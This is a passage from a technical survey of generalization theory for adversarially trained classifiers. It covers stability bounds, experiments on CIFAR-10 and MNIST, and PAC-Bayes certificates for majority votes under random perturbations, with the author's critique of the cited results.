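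The proof covers three models: linear regression, logistic regression and a linear classifier with a smoothed hinge loss (a loss that is zero once the score for the correct label is high enough). It assumes Gaussian inputs, parameters inside a ball, and the small steps already described. Xing and colleagues say they chose Gaussian inputs only to simplify the derivation. For classification, the radius of the ball must also become small relative to the largest input.

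For regression, the errors $x\cdot\theta - y$ must not cluster around zero. This assumption is reasonable for a linear model with noisy labels and far more examples than parameters. A model that fits its training set perfectly violates it, and such overfitting was one of the two sources of kinks that the noise was meant to remove.

The guarantee also changes in kind. Whether the noise avoids the kinks depends on the data, and the proof shows only that it does so for nearly all random training sets, not for every pair, as uniform stability requires. Xing and colleagues therefore switch to a version of hypothesis stability, a weaker notion from Bousquet and Elisseeff that averages over the training sets. For a loss between 0 and $M$ on inputs of moderate size, their bound on the expected square of the generalization gap is

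$$\frac{M^2}{2n} + 3M\,\mathbb{E}\big|\text{change in the adversarial loss on a training example when it is replaced}\big| + \text{a term for very large inputs}.$$

This guarantee is weak because it bounds the square of the gap. If $M = 1$ and replacing an example changes its loss by 0.01 on average, the typical gap can still be about 0.17, the square root of 0.03.

### Simulations with linear regression

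Xing and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data with 1,000 examples and ten input dimensions. The true coefficient vector had length 1, the labels had noise with variance 4, and the attack had an $\ell_2$ radius of $\varepsilon = 2$. They trained for 500 epochs from $\theta = 0$ with a step size of 0.01. After each step, they divided the change in the batch gradient by the change in the parameters to get a rough estimate of the loss's curvature.

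With batches of 100 and no added noise, this ratio averaged 179, and its 99.9% quantile (the value that only one step in a thousand exceeded) was 323. Noise of size 0.01 lowered the quantile to 248, and size 0.02 lowered it to 234. The average fell only to 168. One would expect this if noise mostly prevents rare encounters with kinks. With batches of 10 and noise of size 0.01, however, the quantile was 337, because consecutive gradients come from different batches and small batches vary more.

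The setting is very favourable to the theory. At $\varepsilon = 2$, moving $\theta$ a small distance $s$ away from zero lowers the expected squared error by at most about $2s$, while the attack adds about $7s$. The best robust model is therefore $\theta = 0$, which predicts zero for every input. Training starts at this optimum, which is also a kink in the loss. The experiment also does not involve training on two neighbouring data sets, so it tests the proposed mechanism but not stability itself.

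In a second simulation, the researchers tested inexact attacks, with smaller radii and no noise injection. They computed the exact worst perturbation, added random errors to it, and repeated each setting 100 times. The average generalization gap rose from 0.085 to 0.088 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and from 0.063 to 0.068 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. They report this as support for the theory, but the gap varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of almost 0.2, so each average has a standard error of about 0.02. The increases are much smaller than that, which makes them weak evidence unless the repetitions shared the same data. The rise in adversarial test loss at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, from 4.929 to 4.940, is clearer because the test loss varied much less.

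### Neural networks

Xing and colleagues trained a deep network on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training and with TRADES. They added noise to each layer's parameters in proportion to the spread of that layer's weights, and learned the proportion during training. They used data augmentation, randomly shifting and flipping the images, instead of adding Gaussian noise to the inputs. The table gives averages over five runs, with accuracies in percent and the gap in percentage points.

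| Training | Attack | Added | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | Nothing | 97.2 | 55.5 | 41.7 |
| Plain | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | Augmentation | 72.5 | 52.7 | 19.8 |
| Plain | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | Augmentation and parameter noise | 69.3 | 54.7 | 14.6 |
| Plain | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Nothing | 75.5 | 37.1 | 38.5 |
| Plain | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Augmentation | 50.5 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
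| Plain | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Augmentation and parameter noise | 47.9 | 37.6 | 10.3 |
| TRADES | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | Nothing | 91.4 | 51.6 | 39.9 |
| TRADES | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | Augmentation | 67.6 | 57.0 | 10.6 |
| TRADES | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | Augmentation and parameter noise | 65.9 | 61.5 | 4.4 |

The gap shrinks every time, as the theory predicts, but in plain adversarial training this is almost entirely because training accuracy falls. Test accuracy is about the same with both additions as with neither. Xing and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aimed to reduce the gap, not to improve test performance. With TRADES, test accuracy does rise by almost ten points, and they don't explain why the two methods differ.

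Augmentation also accounts for most of the improvement. Shifting and flipping an image is a large, structured change, unlike the small Gaussian displacement in the theorem, and it could easily reduce overfitting for reasons unrelated to kinks. No row has parameter noise alone, so the table doesn't show its effect without augmentation.

They also compared a single-step $\ell_2$ attack with five-step PGD, at radii from 0.25 to 4. Among networks with robust training accuracy between 70% and 80%, the gap could be much larger with the single-step attack. This fits the claim that accurate attacks help, but they tested each network against the kind of attack it had trained on, so the two gaps measure different errors.

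Their one theorem for neural networks covers two-layer networks. It bounds the average change in the loss, because a bound on the distance between two parameter vectors is of little use with so many parameters. The result has the same form as the noise-injection bound for linear models, with the probability $P$ again in both terms. It holds for full-batch gradient descent with an exact attack, Gaussian inputs and labels from a noisy linear rule.

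Training changes only the first layer, starting very close to zero, and the hidden layer must be extremely wide, with a width that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Under these conditions the network behaves almost like a linear model, and the proof relies on showing that the difference is negligible. The total amount of training is also small. The theorem sets $\alpha T$ to $\ln\ln n$, which is about 2.4 for 50,000 examples, whereas ten passes with a step size of 0.01 give 5,000.

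Xing and colleagues call it an open question how to connect existing stability tools to neural networks, and they present the link between their simple models and the CIFAR-10 results as a conjecture. They also note that attacks work less well on wider networks, but say they have no theory to explain this.

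## The view that instability grows with the size of the perturbation

Xiao and colleagues object that the convex bound of Xing and colleagues does not contain $\varepsilon$, so it can't explain why adversarial training generalizes well when $\varepsilon$ is close to zero and very poorly at $\varepsilon = 16/255$. They measure how sharp the kinks in the loss are, rather than only classifying losses as smooth or non-smooth.

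### How sharp a kink can be

A loss $h$ is $\eta$-approximately $\beta$-smooth if, for any two parameter vectors,

$$\|\nabla h(\theta) - \nabla h(\theta')\| \le \beta\|\theta-\theta'\| + \eta.$$

With $\eta = 0$, this is ordinary smoothness. A positive $\eta$ lets the gradient jump by up to $\eta$ even when $\theta$ hardly changes. For example, the slope of $|\theta|$ jumps by 2 at zero, so it needs $\eta = 2$, while $0.01|\theta|$ needs only $\eta = 0.02$.

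The key lemma, which Xiao and colleagues take from *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, gives $\eta$ for the adversarial loss. Suppose the ordinary loss is $L$-Lipschitz and $\beta$-smooth in $\theta$, and its gradient in $\theta$ changes by at most $L_z$ times a change in the input. ($L_z$ plays the same role as $\kappa$ in the bound for inexact attacks.) Let $u$ be the worst permitted input for $\theta$, and $u'$ the worst for $\theta'$. The gradient of the adversarial loss is the ordinary gradient at the worst input, so

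$$\|\nabla h(\theta) - \nabla h(\theta')\| \le \underbrace{\|\nabla \ell(\theta;u) - \nabla \ell(\theta';u)\|}_{\text{same input, new parameters}} + \underbrace{\|\nabla \ell(\theta';u) - \nabla \ell(\theta';u')\|}_{\text{same parameters, new input}}.$$

The first part is at most $\beta\|\theta-\theta'\|$. Both $u$ and $u'$ lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original input, so they are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, and the second part is at most $2L_z\varepsilon$. The adversarial loss is therefore approximately smooth with $\eta = 2L_z\varepsilon$.

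The lemma's bound can be exact, as it is in the earlier regression example with one parameter, $x = y = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The ordinary loss at a perturbed input $x'$ is $(x'\theta - 1)^2$, and its slope at $\theta = 0$ is $-2x'$. So $L_z = 2$ there, and the lemma's bound on the jump is $2 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 2$. The slope does jump by 2, from $-3$ to $-1$, and halving $\varepsilon$ halves the jump.

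### From one kink to a whole training run

Suppose two runs use training sets that differ in one example, the ordinary loss is convex in $\theta$, and the step size $\alpha$ is small enough. Then a step on a shared example adds at most $\alpha\eta$ to the distance between the runs. If both runs trained on the same perturbed input $u$, the step wouldn't push them apart, because it would be a gradient step on a smooth convex loss. The second run trains on $u'$ instead, which changes its gradient by at most $\eta$ and so its new position by at most $\alpha\eta$.

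With probability $1/n$ the runs use different examples, and the distance grows by at most $2\alpha L$, as in ordinary training. Adding up the steps and multiplying by $L$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_\varepsilon(\theta_T) - \hat R_\varepsilon(\theta_T)\big] \le L\left(\eta + \frac{2L}{n}\right)\sum_{t=1}^T \alpha_t.$$

Xiao and colleagues prove this bound for every convex, approximately smooth loss with step sizes of at most $1/\beta$. When $\varepsilon = 0$, it reduces to the bound of Hardt and colleagues for ordinary training, which answers the original objection.

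Suppose $L = L_z = 1$, $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $n = 50{,}000$, so $\eta$ is about 0.063. After 1,000 steps, the perturbation term $L\eta\alpha T$ is about 0.63 and the sample term $2L^2\alpha T/n$ is 0.0004. More data would shrink only the sample term, by making the replaced example come up less often. The perturbation term would not shrink, because the proof allows a jump of $\eta$ at every shared step and nearly all steps are already shared. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) likewise attributes the extra term to the maximum in the adversarial loss.

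But the figure of 0.63 is much too pessimistic for such a short run. The two runs are identical until one of them draws the replaced example, and the chance of that within 1,000 steps is at most 2%. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the expected gap can't exceed 0.02. The proof counts jumps from the first step, even though the gradients are identical until the runs separate. The overcount matters much less after several passes through the data, when the runs have almost certainly separated.

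The argument above holds for any two permitted inputs $u$ and $u'$, not only the worst ones, so the same bound covers training with an inexact attack. Xiao and colleagues instead add the attack's error to $\varepsilon$ and conclude that weak attacks generalize worse, though they concede that this changes the bound only by a constant factor. Under the shorter argument, the bound is the same for weak and strong attacks, so it gives no reason to prefer a strong one.

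### The gap between √T and T

The new bound contains $\varepsilon$ but grows in proportion to $T$, while the bound of Xing and colleagues grows with $\sqrt T$. With the constants above, the new bound is smaller only for about the first 4,000 steps, which is less than a tenth of one pass.

Xiao and colleagues also give a lower bound. For some convex, approximately smooth losses, the expected distance between the runs is at least of order

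$$\eta\alpha\sqrt T + \frac{L\alpha T}{n}.$$

They take the construction of Bassily and colleagues and multiply the kinked part of the loss by $\eta$, so each step moves a fresh parameter by about $\alpha\eta$. They choose this loss directly and do not show that an attack on some ordinary loss would produce it. Their calculation also uses the gradient over the whole training set. If training draws one random example at a time, the first term needs the factor $\min\{1, T/n\}$ from the lower bound of Xing and colleagues, again because the runs start out identical.

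This leaves a perturbation term of order $T$ in the upper bound and $\sqrt T$ in the lower one, and Xiao and colleagues list the relation between the two rates as future work. For a convex loss and an exact attack, their own inequalities are enough to close the gap. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the runs and $g$ the length of the difference between their gradients on a shared example. They prove that when $g > \eta$, the inner product of the gradient difference and the parameter difference is at least $(g-\eta)^2/\beta$. Convexity makes it non-negative otherwise. Writing $(g-\eta)_+$ for the larger of $g - \eta$ and zero, a step of size $\alpha \le 1/\beta$ gives

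$$d_{t+1}^2 \le d_t^2 - 2\alpha^2(g-\eta)_+^2 + \alpha^2g^2 \le d_t^2 + 2\alpha^2\eta^2,$$

because the middle expression is largest at $g = 2\eta$. The squared distance thus grows by at most a constant per shared step, as in the proof of Bassily and colleagues, but the constant contains $\eta$ instead of $L$. Steps on the replaced example add the usual term, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T - \theta_T'\| \le \sqrt2\,\eta\alpha\sqrt T + \frac{2L\alpha T}{n}.$$

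The difference is large. The table evaluates each bound on the generalization gap with the same illustrative constants.

| Bound | 1,000 steps | One pass | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, smooth loss (Hardt and colleagues) | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Non-smooth loss (Xing and colleagues) | 1.27 | 9.0 | 28.7 |
| Approximately smooth loss (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.63 | 31.4 | 314 |
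| Approximately smooth loss, squared distance | 0.028 | 0.22 | 0.83 |

The improvement depends on an exact attack. With an inexact one, growth proportional to $T$ returns, as in the bound of Xing and colleagues. The constants are also invented, and a real network may have a much larger $L$ or $L_z$.

### Non-convex and strongly convex losses

Without convexity, a shared step can multiply the distance by $1+\alpha\beta$ as well as add $\alpha\eta$. For a loss between 0 and $B$ and step sizes of at most $1/(\beta t)$, Xiao and colleagues bound the gap by

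$$\frac{B\beta + (2L^2 + L\eta n)T}{\beta(n-1)}.$$

For large $n$ this is roughly $L\eta T/\beta$, so the perturbation term again grows with $T$ and doesn't shrink with more data. The bound is also very weak, since it exceeds 1 after about 16 steps with $B = \beta = 1$ and the other constants as before.

The paper's appendix gives a better version of the bound by using the fact that the runs stay identical until they reach the replaced example. With the same step sizes, this version is about $2\sqrt{BL\eta T/(\beta n)}$ when the perturbation term dominates, which is 0.50 after one pass and 1.58 after ten. For a fixed number of passes, it still doesn't improve with more data.

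Strong convexity stops the growth. If the adversarial loss is strongly convex with constant $m$, a shared step first shrinks the distance by the factor $1-\alpha m$ and then adds at most $\alpha\eta$. These effects balance at a distance of about $\eta/m$, and the gap is at most

$$\frac{L\eta}{m} + \frac{2L^2}{mn}$$

for any number of steps. Xiao and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting would disappear under strong convexity, although a penalty proportional to $\varepsilon$ would remain. At $m = 0.1$ that penalty is again 0.63.

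### Early stopping and weight averaging

A small generalization gap is of little use if training has barely begun. What matters is the excess risk, the amount by which the model's adversarial risk exceeds the lowest achievable. It is at most the generalization gap plus the optimization error, which is the amount by which the model's training loss exceeds its minimum. For a convex loss and a fixed step size, Xiao and colleagues add a standard bound on the optimization error to their own bound on the gap:

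$$\text{excess risk} \le L\eta\alpha T + \frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n} + \frac{D^2}{\alpha T} + L^2\alpha,$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. Training longer lowers the third term and raises the first two. Setting the derivative with respect to $T$ to zero gives the best stopping time and the bound at that time:

$$T^* = \frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{L\eta + 2L^2/n}}, \qquad \text{excess risk} \le 2D\sqrt{L\eta + \frac{2L^2}{n}} + L^2\alpha.$$

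With $D = 1$ and the earlier constants, the best stopping time $T^*$ is about 400 steps and the bound is 0.51. Without an attack, $T^*$ would be about 15,800 steps and the bound would be 0.02. In ordinary training $T^*$ grows with $\sqrt n$, but under attack it would stay at about 400 steps even with unlimited data.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that this may explain robust overfitting, which would begin once $L\eta\alpha T$ outweighs the other terms. In their image experiments, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger $\varepsilon$, which supports this explanation. But an upper bound can rise while the risk falls, and $T^*$ depends heavily on how tight the bound is. If the $\sqrt T$ version replaces the first term, $T^*$ moves to about 3,600 steps and the bound falls to 0.09. In practice nobody knows the constants, and they recommend choosing the stopping point on held-out data.

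They apply the same reasoning to two other common techniques. A cyclic learning rate rises steadily from zero to a peak and then falls back to zero. If the peak is $2\alpha$, the step sizes add up to the same total as with a fixed step size of $\alpha$ over the same number of steps, so the bound is the same. The technique helps only if it reaches a good solution in fewer steps, which makes it a kind of early stopping.

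Weight averaging returns the average of all the parameter vectors from training instead of the last one. With a fixed step size, the bound on the distance between the two runs grows linearly from zero, so its average over training is half its final value. The distance between the two averaged vectors is at most the average distance between the runs. Averaging therefore halves the bound on the generalization gap, from about 0.63 to 0.31 in the example, and doesn't change the bound on the optimization error.

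Xiao and colleagues state this result for any step sizes up to $1/\beta$, but averaging halves the bound only when the step size is fixed or follows a symmetric schedule, such as the cyclic one. When the steps shrink like $1/t$, most of the separation can happen early, so it affects nearly every vector in the average. Over 1,000 such steps, averaging lowers the bound by only about 13%.

### Replacing worst-case constants

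The constant $L$ and uniform stability both describe the worst case, whatever the data distribution. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) replaces uniform stability with on-average stability, which averages over random training sets and random replacements. For convex losses, the paper keeps the assumption of approximate smoothness and considers a single pass over the training set in random order. It also assumes that the gradient on a random example differs from the average gradient by a typical amount of at most $\sigma$.

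Let $r$ be the amount by which the adversarial risk at the starting parameters exceeds the lowest achievable. For a fixed step size, their bound on the expected gap is

$$L\eta\alpha T + \frac{2L\alpha T}{n}\Big((1+\sqrt2)\sigma + 2\sqrt{L\eta}\Big) + \frac{4L\sqrt{\alpha rT}}{n}.$$

The improvement comes from steps on the replaced example, where a typical gradient length takes the place of $L$. The perturbation term is the same as in the earlier bound. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $r = 1$ and the other constants as before, the terms divided by $n$ fall from 0.02 to about 0.017 after one pass, while the perturbation term stays at 31. The refinement is therefore useful mainly when $\varepsilon$ is close to zero.

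For non-convex losses, Wang and colleagues also assume that the second derivatives of the ordinary loss with respect to $\theta$ are Lipschitz in both $\theta$ and the input. This lets them replace $\beta$ in the exponent of the bound with a quantity that is small when the loss is fairly flat around the starting point, on average over the data. They also replace the largest possible loss $B$ with the trained model's expected adversarial risk, although that risk is part of what the bound should ideally control.

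The theorem requires extremely small steps. The step size at step $t$ is $c/t$, where $c$ can be at most $1/(8(\beta\ln T)^2)$ and must also meet other limits. With $\beta = L = 1$ and $T = 50{,}000$, all the steps together can move the parameters by at most about 0.012.

Wang and colleagues wanted a bound that changes under data poisoning, in which someone alters the training data to spoil the model. They adversarially trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 and tested them on data poisoned in the same way. Three of the poisoning methods reduced the robust generalization gap. On CIFAR-100, stronger poisoning reduced both the gap and robust test accuracy. A uniform-stability bound with fixed constants would not change, whereas $r$ and $\sigma$ depend on the data. The direction of the change matches the theory, but the experiments don't test the size of the bound.

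### Training across several learners

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extend the analysis to $K$ learners with $N$ examples each. At every step, each learner takes an adversarial gradient step on its own data and then averages its parameters with those of its neighbours in a communication network. The loss is convex and meets the same Lipschitz conditions as before, and each input has a single worst perturbation. For every learner, the expected gap is at most

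$$2L\left(L_z\varepsilon + \frac{L}{KN}\right)\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t.$$

This is the bound of Xiao and colleagues with $n = KN$. The argument still holds with averaging, because averaging can't move the two runs further apart than they already are on average. With ten learners holding equal amounts of data, the sample term is a tenth of its value for one learner, but the perturbation term is unchanged.

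The bound is also the same for every communication network, including one with no links. This is plausible because the gap here is between a learner's risk on new data and its average loss on everyone's training data. With ten learners and no links, each learner is not trained on nine tenths of that data.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the result with logistic regression on simulated 200-dimensional data, using ten learners with ten examples each. The robust generalization gap grew with both $\varepsilon$ and $T$ in all four communication networks. The gap was smaller when every learner communicated with every other than when they all worked alone, which the bound doesn't explain.

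### Training on random perturbations

If the perturbation term comes from an attacker that reacts to the parameters, random noise should not produce it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *PRBench*, a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation. They assume that the network's outputs and their gradient in $\theta$ are Lipschitz in the parameters and the input. From this they show that the adversarial loss is approximately smooth, and they apply the non-convex theorem of Xiao and colleagues.

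Their version loses the main advantage of the original because the jump in the gradient contains a term, equal to twice the network's Lipschitz constant in $\theta$, that doesn't vanish as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. The term appears because they allow a perturbation of any size to change the predicted probabilities completely. Using their assumption that the outputs are Lipschitz in the input would make the term proportional to $\varepsilon$ again.

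Zhang and colleagues claim that there is no jump when training on random perturbations. This is correct for corruption training, which adds random noise to each input. The noise doesn't depend on the parameters, so one can compare two runs that receive the same noise. A shared step is then an ordinary gradient step.

Zhang and colleagues make the same claim for a method based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which samples many perturbations and trains only on those with the highest losses, but their proof has a gap. The method drops any loss below a threshold, which creates a kink where a loss crosses it. They show that the gradient jumps by at most $L$ there, but smoothness requires the change in the gradient to shrink along with the change in $\theta$. They therefore prove only approximate smoothness, with $\eta$ of up to $L$.

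The benchmark's results for one network on CIFAR-10 appear below, with accuracies in percent and gaps in percentage points. The attack is 20-step PGD, and the random perturbations are uniform with a radius of 0.03. Adversarial logit pairing is adversarial training with an added penalty when the attack changes the network's outputs.

| Training | Test accuracy under attack | Gap under attack | Gap under random perturbations |
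|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Uniform noise | 0.05 | 0.04 | 4.8 |
| CVaR | 33.5 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| PGD | 49.5 | 25.0 | 11.4 |
| TRADES | 53.2 | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 54.1 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

Zhang and colleagues take the smaller gaps of the noise-based methods as support for their theory. The gap under attack is poor evidence for noise training, because a network that misclassifies almost every attacked image in both training and testing has almost no gap. The gap under random perturbations is a fairer comparison, and both noise-based methods have much smaller gaps than PGD by that measure. But adversarial logit pairing has a gap close to theirs and smaller than that of ordinary training. At a radius of 0.08, its gap is 5.9 points, slightly below the 6.2 of uniform noise.

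Zhang and colleagues use a further theorem to explain why such penalties give good results. If the penalty keeps the network's outputs nearly constant under attack, the jump in the gradient can shrink, but too heavy a penalty can make the loss less smooth.

The gaps under random perturbations also seem to include errors that the network makes without noise. PGD training scores 99.6% on the benchmark's random-perturbation test, which counts only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. A gap of 11.4 points is impossible on that measure, so the calculation must also include images that it misclassifies without noise. Part of the difference between the methods may therefore come from their accuracy on unperturbed images, which is unrelated to kinks in the adversarial loss.

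## The view that robustness should be bounded on average over perturbations and models

In stability theory, the maximum over perturbations causes the difficulty. Viallard and colleagues remove this maximum from the quantity they bound, using a PAC-Bayes theorem to bound how often a weighted vote of models mislabels a randomly perturbed input. Farnia, Zhang and Tse had applied PAC-Bayes theory to adversarial risk in 2018, but only for particular networks and attacks.

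### From the worst perturbation to a distribution

The labels are $-1$ and $+1$. Each voter $v$ returns a number between $-1$ and $+1$, whose sign is the predicted label and whose size is a kind of confidence. The posterior $Q$ weights the voters, and the majority vote is

$$V_Q(x) = \mathrm{sign}\big(\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\, v(x)\big).$$

An attacker wants a perturbation $u$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ for which the vote $V_Q(x+u) \ne y$. The vote's error is either 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search. Viallard and colleagues call this problem intractable. In practice, an attack drops the sign function and follows the gradient of the average score, which may miss the worst perturbation. A PAC-Bayes bound on the adversarial loss would need such a search for every voter on every training example.

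Their alternative is to give each example a probability distribution $\omega_{x,y}$ over perturbations, which can be uniform noise or cluster around the result of an attack. They describe their bounds as valid for any kind of attack because the theorems hold for any choice of distribution. Each certificate still covers only the distribution used to compute it, but one can cover ten distributions at once by replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/10$, which adds only about 2.3 to the KL divergence in the bound.

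The averaged adversarial risk is the probability that the vote mislabels an example after one random perturbation:

$$R_{\mathrm{avg}}(V_Q) = \Pr_{(x,y),\; u\sim\omega_{x,y}}\big(V_Q(x+u)\neq y\big).$$

Viallard and colleagues concede that this can be too optimistic, since a single draw may easily miss a perturbation that fools the vote. They therefore also define the averaged-max adversarial risk, which draws $k$ perturbations independently and counts an error if any of them works:

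$$R_{\max,k}(V_Q) = \Pr\big(V_Q(x+u_j)\neq y \text{ for at least one } j \le k\big).$$

This is the success rate of an attacker who gets $k$ random tries per input. With $k=1$ the two risks are the same.

PAC-Bayes theorems bound the average loss of individual voters, and neither risk has that form. Bastian and colleagues note that most PAC-Bayes work on majority votes meets this problem and bounds a substitute. Here the substitutes use a linear loss, which is 0 if the average score is fully on the right side and 1 if it is fully on the wrong side:

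$$G_{\mathrm{avg}}(Q) = \mathbb{E}\,\tfrac12\Big[1 - y\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}v(x+u)\Big], \qquad G_{\max,k}(Q) = \mathbb{E}\,\tfrac12\Big[1 - \min_{j\le k}\, y\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}v(x+u_j)\Big].$$

If all voters return exactly $-1$ or $+1$, $G_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the Gibbs risk on perturbed inputs. As with the ordinary Gibbs risk, the linear loss is at least one half whenever the vote is wrong, so

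$$R_{\mathrm{avg}}(V_Q) \le 2\,G_{\mathrm{avg}}(Q), \qquad R_{\max,k}(V_Q) \le 2\,G_{\max,k}(Q).$$

This is the familiar factor of two, and Viallard and colleagues leave sharper bounds that use the diversity of the voters to future work.

### The averaged risk and the number of perturbations

The first theorem bounds $G_{\mathrm{avg}}$. Let $\hat G_{\mathrm{avg}}(Q)$ be the average linear loss over all $nk$ perturbed training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

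$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat G_{\mathrm{avg}}(Q)\,\big\|\,G_{\mathrm{avg}}(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}}{n}.$$

This is the kl form of the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound with perturbed data, and $k$ does not appear on the right-hand side. With 5,000 images and 100 perturbations of each, the theorem uses 500,000 perturbed images, but the penalty is the same as for 5,000 images.

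Perturbations of the same image are not independent evidence about new images. Viallard and colleagues handle this dependence with a chromatic PAC-Bayes bound, a result by Ralaivola and colleagues for dependent data. The bound uses a graph with one point for each perturbed example, where two points are joined if they come from the same original. The points are coloured so that joined points have different colours. Each of the $n$ originals has $k$ perturbed versions, all joined to each other, so the colouring needs $k$ colours, and each colour contains $n$ independent examples. The bound divides the total number of points, $nk$, by the number of colours, $k$, so the effective sample size is $n$.

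A shorter argument also works. For a fixed voter, averaging the loss over the $k$ perturbations of each example leaves $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, and the standard theorem applies to them directly. More perturbations can make each average less noisy, but the theorem must also hold when all perturbations of an example have the same effect, in which case extra draws don't reduce the noise.

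### The averaged-max risk and disagreement between voters

$G_{\max,k}$ is harder to bound because the attacker chooses one perturbation against the whole vote. The loss is then no longer an average of the voters' separate losses. Viallard and colleagues restore that form by letting each voter face its own worst perturbation, which can only raise the average. For each voter, the worst losses on the $n$ examples are independent, and the standard theorem gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $Q$,

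$$G_{\max,k}(Q) \le \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\max_{j\le k}\tfrac12\big(1-y_iv(x_i+u_{ij})\big) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Evaluating this per-voter bound requires computing the loss of every voter on every perturbation, which the authors say can take a long time. They therefore derive a second, looser bound that uses the loss of the vote itself. It relies on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

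For training example $i$, let $\rho_i^v$ put all its weight on the perturbation that is worst for voter $v$, and let $\pi_i$ be a distribution over the $k$ perturbations that is the same for all voters. Replacing $\rho_i^v$ by $\pi_i$ changes the expected loss by at most the distance between them. Once all voters face the same perturbations, their average loss is at most the loss of the vote at its worst perturbation. The result is the shared bound:

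$$G_{\max,k}(Q) \le \hat G_{\max,k}(Q) + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\mathrm{TV}(\rho_i^v\|\pi_i) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

The middle term measures how much the voters disagree about which perturbation is worst. Since $\rho_i^v$ puts all its weight on a single perturbation, its distance from $\pi_i$ is 1 minus the weight that $\pi_i$ gives to that perturbation. The term is smallest when $\pi_i$ puts all its weight on the perturbation that is worst for the largest share of voters, and it then equals 1 minus that share.

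Suppose three equally weighted voters classify an image under three perturbations, and each voter fails on a different one. The vote is correct every time, and its linear loss is 1/3. The per-voter loss is 1 because each voter fails at its own worst perturbation. In the shared bound, the disagreement term is 2/3, and adding the linear loss again gives 1. Both bounds get worse as the voters correct more of each other's errors, although this is what makes a vote robust.

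### Why the attack targets the prior vote

Both theorems require binary labels and independent examples from one distribution. Neither the prior nor the voters may depend on the sample used in the bound, so both are learned on separate data.

The perturbation distribution $\omega$ must not depend on the posterior either. The posterior is learned from all the training examples, so if the attack targeted the posterior vote $V_Q$, the perturbation of one image would depend on all the others, which would break the independence the proof relies on. But $\omega$ may depend on the prior, which is already fixed. The certificate therefore uses perturbations that attack the prior vote $V_P$, while a real attacker would attack $V_Q$. If the posterior is close to the prior, an attack on one vote will often work on the other, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

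This condition rules out an $\omega$ that always returns the worst perturbation for $V_Q$, because such an $\omega$ depends on $Q$. With that choice, the averaged risk would equal the adversarial risk.

Viallard and colleagues make one small exception to the separation of data. They train a sequence of candidate priors on the separate data, but use the bound's own sample to choose among them. To account for this choice, they use a union bound, which gives each of the $T$ candidates a failure probability of $\delta/T$ so that all the bounds hold together with probability $1-\delta$. For 20 candidates, this adds $\ln 20$, or about 3, to the KL divergence in the bound.

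### An algorithm that minimizes its own bound

The voters in the experiments are differentiable decision trees. At each branch, a tree sends the input left with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of a random half of the pixels. Each leaf holds a score between $-1$ and $+1$, and the tree returns the expected score. This changes smoothly with the input, so gradient attacks work on the tree.

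Training uses two separate sets of images, one of about 7,000 and one of exactly 5,000:

1. On the first set, the algorithm trains the trees and their prior weights for 20 epochs. It attacks the current vote on each batch and lowers the linear loss on the perturbed images.
2. After each epoch, it attacks that epoch's vote on the 5,000 images of the second set. It keeps the trees and prior from the epoch with the lowest linear loss there.
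3. It then freezes the trees and trains only the posterior weights, for another 20 epochs on the second set. Here the gradient steps lower the bound itself, so they trade training loss against KL divergence.
4. It returns the posterior from the epoch with the lowest bound.

Training uses one new perturbation per image at a time. With only one perturbation, the voters cannot disagree, so training this way never reduces the disagreement term.

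To compute the certificate, the authors run a 20-step attack on the prior vote and make 100 copies of the resulting perturbation, adding separate uniform noise of up to 0.01 per pixel to each. The attack is either PGD or IFGSM, which repeats FGSM without a random start. The radius is 1 for the $\ell_2$ norm and 0.1 for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. As a weaker defence for comparison, they also train on uniform noise alone.

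They test each setting with two sets of voters, the trees as trained and the same trees reduced to the sign of their output. The table gives results under the PGD-type attack with the $\ell_2$ norm, for telling apart handwritten 1s and 7s from the MNIST dataset. Risks come from about 2,000 test images. Elsewhere in the results the first theorem gives values above 1, which the kl form alone can't do, so the bounds include the factor of two.

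| Training | Voters | Averaged risk | Its bound | Averaged-max risk | Shared bound | Per-voter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Sign | 0.263 | 0.577 | 0.325 | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| No defence | Real-valued | 0.276 | 0.448 | 0.326 | 1.667 | 0.515 |
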